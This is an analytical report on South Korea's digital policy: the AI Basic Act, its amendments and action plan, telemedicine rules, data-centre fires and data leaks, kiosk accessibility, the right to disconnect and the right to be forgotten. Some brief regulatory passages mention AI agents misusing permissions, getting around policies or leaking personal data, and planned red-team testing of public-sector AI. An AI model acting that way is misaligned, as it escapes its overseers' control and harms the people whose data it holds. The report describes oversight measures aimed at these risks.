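Civil-society groups mostly object that the Act protects industry better than people. The South Korean group Jinbonet, in a report for the international digital rights network APC (2025), described the Act as a law focused on industrial development. In an academic analysis, *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, 양승엽 (2025) similarly found that the Act combines the European emphasis on basic rights with the American emphasis on promoting industry, but leans towards industry.

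The campaigners have a strong case that the Act does too little for people affected by AI, such as job applicants rejected by an AI system. The Act recognises them as a group and states as a principle that they should be able to get a meaningful explanation. But it gives them no complaints procedure and no new way to claim compensation.

The ministry's interpretation weakens their position further. An employer that simply uses someone else's hiring software counts as a "user" of AI, so the duties fall on the software company, with which the applicant has no dealings. If a person makes the final decision, the software may not count as high-impact, even though people who rely on a system's recommendation can easily pass on its bias.

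The government responds that the Act should start with the minimum regulation necessary, to avoid holding back a young industry. That is a reasonable argument for light penalties in the first year, but a less convincing one for leaving out a complaints procedure, which would cost most companies little unless their systems harmed people.

Companies complain that the Act is vague. The Center for Free Enterprise (2025) reported in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* that businesses welcomed a clear legal basis and promised state support, but feared that the government could apply the high-impact category very widely. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a paper for the American think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025) praised the Act's support for data infrastructure and talent. They argued that its definition of AI was too broad, and that the computing threshold and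 the high-impact process would create paperwork without making companies more accountable.

Kim and Omaar are right that computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model can do harm and a larger one may be harmless. But developers can calculate it before releasing a model, and the threshold is so high that few companies will have to do the paperwork soon.

The ministry was more generous to industry than to campaigners. Besides pausing fines, it published guidelines on each of the main duties and opened a help desk for companies. Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, called this approach a useful example for regulators elsewhere, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. But the company has to follow the rules itself, so it probably welcomed a year without fines. The guidelines also did not settle the main complaint, as companies were still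 worried about the high-impact criteria six months after the Act took effect, according to 이데일리.

### Amendments

The first amendments to the AI Basic Act came quickly. From 21 July 2026, public bodies had to consider AI products and services first when buying, and the state had a legal basis for supporting people who have difficulty using AI. Neither change added to the Act's safety duties.

안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the AI Basic Act introduced between 22 June and 3 August, all still pending on 7 August. A bill from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party would have the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its backers argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for dangerous models. They overlook the Act's duties on large models,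 though those duties are of little use if no model qualifies.

A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and to manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. A bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party would extend the high-impact category to systems that assign work or manage staff, which would fill one of the gaps in the protection of people affected by AI. Other bills would adjust the labelling duty, tighten security in public bodies and add children to the groups that the state must protect.

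### The action plan for 2026 to 2028

The Act provides for a national AI master plan every three years, and the action plan of February 2026 is the first. The National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) drafted it in about three months, over about a hundred meetings, and presented it to 330 organisations before finishing it. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for 121 of the recommendations, far more than any other ministry. More than four-fifths of the recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

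This is a more demanding format than the 2024 plan's, at least as newspapers reported it, because anyone can check whether a ministry missed a date. It also focuses much more on competition. The government is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028, and the ministry is to found a national institute for superintelligence research by the end of 2026.

The action plan's security tasks are mostly about attacks, leaks and malfunctions, while the 2023 guide began with unfair decisions about people. By the end of 2026, the ministry is to set up an industry-led centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems, and a way of continuously checking the country's own AI models. By mid-2027, the National Intelligence Service is to build a testing system for the public sector, in which private security experts and hackers try to make AI systems fail or reveal personal data.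 The agency is also to prepare for the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The committee limited the intelligence service's role. The service may help in the private sector only when a ministry asks, and it must report on its AI work and budget to the National Assembly as the law requires. The limits probably reflect unease about an agency with a history of interfering in domestic politics.

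The ministry and the Personal Information Protection Commission have until the end of 2026 to work out how to stop AI agents from misusing their permissions, getting around policies or leaking personal data. Kim Hyun's bill would make part of that work a legal duty for companies.

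## What happened to the plan's other priority tasks?

Of the other five priority tasks, telemedicine and accessibility have made the most legal progress. A permanent legal basis for doctors to treat patients remotely takes effect on 24 December 2026, and a Digital Inclusion Act has applied since January. The other three tasks have gone less well. South Korea had a huge government computer failure and several very large data leaks after the plan came out. The government has mostly offered encouragement and practical help to workers who get messages at night and people with embarrassing old posts.

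### Telemedicine

Since 2002, the Medical Service Act has let medical professionals work with one another remotely but not treat patients remotely, according to The Korea Times. The government made an exception on 24 February 2020 to stop Covid-19 from spreading inside hospitals and clinics. 김진숙 and 이얼 (2023), in *비대면진료 관련 입법 현황과 법적 쟁점*, trace the exception to general provisions on disease control and on the government's power to direct medical institutions. They work for the research institute of the Korean Medical Association, the main doctors' body. They think the safety of a permanent system depends on which patients, illnesses and institutions it covers, what technology doctors use, and who is liable when something goes wrong.

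In June 2023, after lowering the Covid alert level, the government replaced the exception with a pilot scheme, mainly for clinics and returning patients. That December it relaxed the limits on first visits and let patients of all ages use the scheme at night and on holidays. It opened the scheme to everyone in February 2024, when junior doctors walked out over plans to train more doctors. When the plan appeared in May, patients could already consult a doctor by phone or video, but no law guaranteed that this would continue.

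The plan promised to amend the Medical Service Act, a task for the Ministry of Health and Welfare. According to Asia Business Daily, the government also wanted to better protect health data and prevent prescription forgery. The National Assembly passed the amendment on 2 December 2025, 15 years after the first such bill. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Telemedicine* lists four principles behind it: in-person care remains the norm, clinics provide most remote care, returning patients get priority, and no institution may offer only telemedicine.

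The amendment also lets certain patients have medicine delivered, including people on islands, registered disabled people and patients with rare diseases. Everyone else still has to get it from a pharmacy. Doctors may not prescribe narcotics or psychotropic drugs remotely. Platforms that connect doctors and patients must register with the health ministry and may not take money for referrals or steer patients towards particular clinics or pharmacies (Lee, 2025, *Gov't to enforce non-face-to-face care Medical Service Act*).

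The Act left the most disputed limits to the health ministry, which published draft rules in October 2026. Under the draft, a patient who has not seen a doctor at the same clinic in person for the same symptoms within six months counts as a first-time patient. This can include someone who has taken the same blood pressure tablets for years but has changed clinics. 윤 (2026), in *초진 비대면진료, 환자 주소지 시·도 내 의원으로 제한*, set out the main limits:

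- First-time patients may normally use only clinics in their own province or metropolitan city.
- They may get seven days' medicine, or up to 30 days' once if they need to continue an existing treatment.
- Remote consultations may make up no more than 30% of a clinic's total over six months.
- A doctor may hold an average of 500 a month, not counting those at night or on holidays.
- Doctors may not normally prescribe obesity drugs remotely.

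Platforms with at least 100,000 members would also have to apply for certification.

For many patients, the permanent system would be more restrictive than the pilot, which let doctors prescribe 90 days' medicine to first-time patients. Doctors and pharmacists want further restrictions. The medical association asked the health ministry to drop the 30-day exception or cut it to 14 days, and to limit first visits to the patient's city, county or district. The pharmacists' association pointed out that nobody can check whether another clinic has already used a patient's one 30-day exception.

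The start-ups that run the platforms object that the limits address a problem that hardly exists. According to 박 (2026), in *중기부, 비대면진료 법규 현장 의견 청취*, their association said that doctors had prescribed restricted medicines in only 0.06% of 7.3 million pilot consultations, and that a centre for reporting illegal telemedicine had received 17 reports. But 0.06% is more than 4,000 cases, and neither figure measures how often doctors missed something that an examination would have caught, which is the main medical worry about first visits.

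The start-ups have a better case against the regional limit. According to Lee (2026), in *Subordinate regulations for telemedicine first visits in progress*, they say more than 60% of users turn to clinics in other regions at night, on holidays or when their usual clinic is closed. Legislators wanted the limit to keep patients from all drifting to Seoul hospitals or a few telemedicine specialists, and to let doctors quickly send patients for in-person care. The cap on each clinic's remote consultations already does much to prevent that drift. Access to in-person care is the more serious concern, though a patient with a sore throat at midnight may care more about finding any doctor.

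The rules were still in draft four weeks before the Act was due to apply. On 26 November the minister for small businesses, Lee So-young, met four of the start-ups and promised to ask the health ministry to adjust any excessive rules.

### Digital disasters, cyber threats and crime

On 15 October 2022, a battery fire at a data centre in Pangyo cut off Kakao's services. Most South Koreans use Kakao's app for messages, and many use it for payments and taxis. Kakao took more than five days to restore everything. The ministry found that the company had kept essential management tools only in that building, so its servers elsewhere could not take over properly.

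In November 2023, civil servants could not log in to the local government network, and residents could not get official certificates at counters or online. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety eventually traced the fault to a router.

In December 2022, legislators responded to the Kakao fire by extending the disaster-management duties of telecoms companies and broadcasters to large online services and data centres. Internet companies had helped defeat a similar bill in 2020 by arguing that it duplicated existing rules. That argument became much harder to make after the fire stopped payments and taxis across the country. In March 2023, the ministry said it would also draft a single law on the safety of digital services to combine rules from several statutes.

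The priority task therefore began with a fairly clear lesson about keeping working copies of important systems in more than one place, but the government had not applied that lesson to its own systems. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses much of the central government's computing. Officials first counted 647 systems down and later raised the number to 709. The fire also destroyed a shared drive where about 125,000 officials kept their work files. The drive held about 858 terabytes and had no backup elsewhere.

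Workers had been moving the batteries, and police found that they had not cut the power properly. That explains how the fire started, but not why it could stop so much of the government. After the Kakao outage, the head of the same service had said it could recover within three hours if the Daejeon centre went down. Duplicate systems are expensive, and no government would duplicate all of them, but a drive full of official files needed at least one copy in another building.

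Private companies did badly in 2025 too:

| Company | What happened | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, mobile operator | Hackers stole data from subscribers' SIM cards | About 23 million subscribers |
| KT, telecoms company | Criminals used illegal miniature base stations to charge payments to customers' phones | 368 customers, about 240 million won |
| Lotte Card, credit card company | Hackers stole customer data | Nearly 3 million customers |
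| Coupang, online retailer | Someone gained access to names, contact details and addresses | About 33.7 million accounts |

The ministry's investigation of SK Telecom found that attackers had planted malware as early as August 2021. The company had discovered infected servers in 2022 but failed to report them. The Personal Information Protection Commission fined it about 134.8 billion won, a record at the time. Coupang first reported that its breach affected about 4,500 accounts, then gave the much higher figure less than two weeks later.

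The intrusion began nearly three years before the 2024 plan, so it would be unfair to blame the plan for it. The plan could have led companies to find and disclose such intrusions sooner, but there is little sign that it did.

Legislators responded to the leaks by moving to raise the maximum fine for the most serious or repeated breaches from 3% of a company's turnover to 10%. The stronger objection to fines this large is that they give companies a reason to keep breaches quiet, so they will probably work only if hiding a breach costs a company clearly more than reporting it. Companies can also object that the fines punish the victim of a crime, but this argument is weak when the company ignored warnings for years.

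### Accessibility and alternative means

South Korean shops, restaurants and stations have replaced many of their staff with self-service kiosks. These shut out some people, such as wheelchair users who cannot reach the screen (UNDP, 2025). Older people have similar trouble when they need an app to call a taxi or book a train. Some also miss out on bank fee exemptions.

The ministry shares this task with the Ministry of Health and Welfare, which is responsible for the law against disability discrimination. That law was already forcing changes before the plan. Its requirement to provide accessible kiosks applied first to public bodies and then to private businesses in stages based on their size, according to Smart City Korea (2024). Owners of older machines had until 28 January 2026 to comply.

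Small businesses complained about the cost of accessible kiosks. From January 2025, shops of about 50 square metres or more with fewer than 100 employees had to choose an accessible model whenever they bought a new kiosk. If they did not, they faced fines of up to 30 million won, which could easily exceed the price of the machine. Asia Business Daily's *A 30 Million Won Fine for Stores Without Installation* reported that owners sympathised with the aim but found the requirement a burden.

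The government responded by giving some businesses an easier way to comply. Accessible kiosks need features such as voice guidance, raised buttons and adjustable screens or heights, but smaller businesses that qualify can provide an assistive device or help from staff instead, according to KMA's *New Accessibility Mandate for Automated Kiosks* (2026). This may suit many customers better, because someone who finds any touchscreen confusing gains more from staff help than from voice guidance.

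The National Assembly passed the Digital Inclusion Act on 26 December 2024, the same day as the AI Basic Act, and both took effect on 22 January 2026. The Digital Inclusion Act describes digital inclusion as an environment in which everyone can benefit equally from digital technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Kiosk Usage Becomes More Convenient"... Digital Inclusion Act Passes National Assembly*. Earlier policy had concentrated on closing the digital divide, mostly by giving disadvantaged groups equipment and training. MLex's *South Korea set to enforce law to promote inclusive use of AI* (2026) reported that the Act grew out of a view that this approach was not enough to prevent discrimination.

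Most of the Act's duties fall on government. The ministry must draw up a national plan every three years, and public authorities are to assess how their policies affect people who struggle with technology and to support digital skills training. The main change for businesses is that companies that make or rent out kiosks now share responsibility for making them accessible. This is sensible because a café owner can only buy the kiosks that manufacturers sell.

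The task also included securing alternatives for people who do not use digital services at all, and this part has produced fewer results. Better kiosks and more training help people use digital services, but they do little for someone who wants to buy a train ticket from a clerk with cash. The charter went further on this point, though it addressed only public services.

### The right to disconnect

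The plan had a modest aim for workers, which was to foster a culture that respects rest when employees receive messages outside working hours, according to The Korea Times. Such a change depends on managers deciding not to send the messages, whereas a legal right would let employees ignore them but would need some penalty or protection to back it up.

Some large companies had already tried the cultural approach, for example by banning work messages on KakaoTalk after 10 p.m., but it does not seem to have had much effect. The Nation's *Two-thirds of Koreans contacted for work after hours* (2026) reported on an October 2025 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 66% said that a superior had contacted them outside working hours at least once in the past year. About a fifth said it happened once or twice a week. The survey does not show whether after-hours contact had become less common since the plan.

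Legislators have proposed a legal right to disconnect after work several times. Bills introduced between 2016 and 2020 failed because critics called them excessive regulation. Critics usually worry about emergencies and about firms with customers abroad, which cannot stop work at six. A later bill was meant to address this by leaving room for occasional emergencies. It covered only employers who repeatedly and continuously gave instructions after hours, with fines of up to 5 million won, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Let's Rest After Work"... 5 Million Won Fine Proposed*. It did not become law either.

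President Lee Jae-myung's government took up the right to disconnect as part of a campaign against long working hours. On 30 December 2025, unions, employers and the government agreed on measures to reduce working time, and the Ministry of Employment and Labor announced that it would legislate for the right. South Koreans worked an average of 1,859 hours in 2024, and the government wants to cut that to the OECD average of 1,708 by 2030, according to The Star's *Workers in South Korea may soon be able to ignore late-night work messages* (2026).

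Diplomatic Courier's *South Korea to reduce real working hours* reported that the right to disconnect was to go into a new law supporting shorter working hours. But the labour ministry was considering incentives, with no general ban or penalties. Companies that adopted their own rules, or agreed on rules with a union, might get money or an award. This approach is closer to the 2024 plan than the word "right" suggests. The companies most likely to apply for an award are those that already avoid contacting staff outside working hours, and employees elsewhere would have little protection.

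The Assembly passed one part of the wider programme in May 2026, an amendment to the Labor Standards Act. According to Crowe (2026), the amendment gives workers more choice over their breaks and lets them take annual leave by the hour. It is unclear whether the law meant to contain the right to disconnect has passed.

### The right to be forgotten

In April 2023, the Personal Information Protection Commission opened a service to help people remove posts they made as teenagers and can no longer delete themselves, for example because they lost the account password. Applicants show that they wrote the post, and the commission's staff help them ask the website to delete it or hide it from searches. The service handled about 10,800 requests in its first eight months.

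At first the service was open to people aged 24 or under who wanted to remove posts they had made before turning 18. In January 2024, four months before the plan, the commission extended it to people under 30 and to posts made before age 19.

The plan referred more broadly to helping people erase online records they no longer wanted, which could include other people's posts about them. The commission had announced in 2022 that it planned to give children and teenagers a legal right of this kind by 2024, covering, for example, photographs their parents had shared, but it missed that date.

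Critics of a right to be forgotten fear that people will use it to hide things the public should know. A politician, or a doctor with a record of malpractice, might want an old news report taken down. The deletion service largely avoids this problem because it deals only with what applicants wrote themselves when they were young. There are exceptions, such as a candidate for office who posted racist remarks at 18, but most people would probably accept these to give ordinary teenagers a fresh start.

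Posts by other people are much harder to deal with. South Korean law already lets people ask a website to remove a post that they claim invades their privacy or defames them, and the website can block the post for up to 30 days while the parties argue. Free-speech groups complain that companies and politicians use this to silence critics, because a website has more to lose by refusing a request than by granting it. The Personal Information Protection Act exempts data that news organisations use for reporting from most of its rules, but a blogger or a dissatisfied customer may not get the same exemption.

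A wider right would therefore need a way to weigh each request against the public interest, preferably before the post is taken down. A parent's photograph of a child in the bath should clearly come down. But a former pupil who writes about who bullied them at school has a strong claim to keep the post online, even if the person named was also a child at the time.
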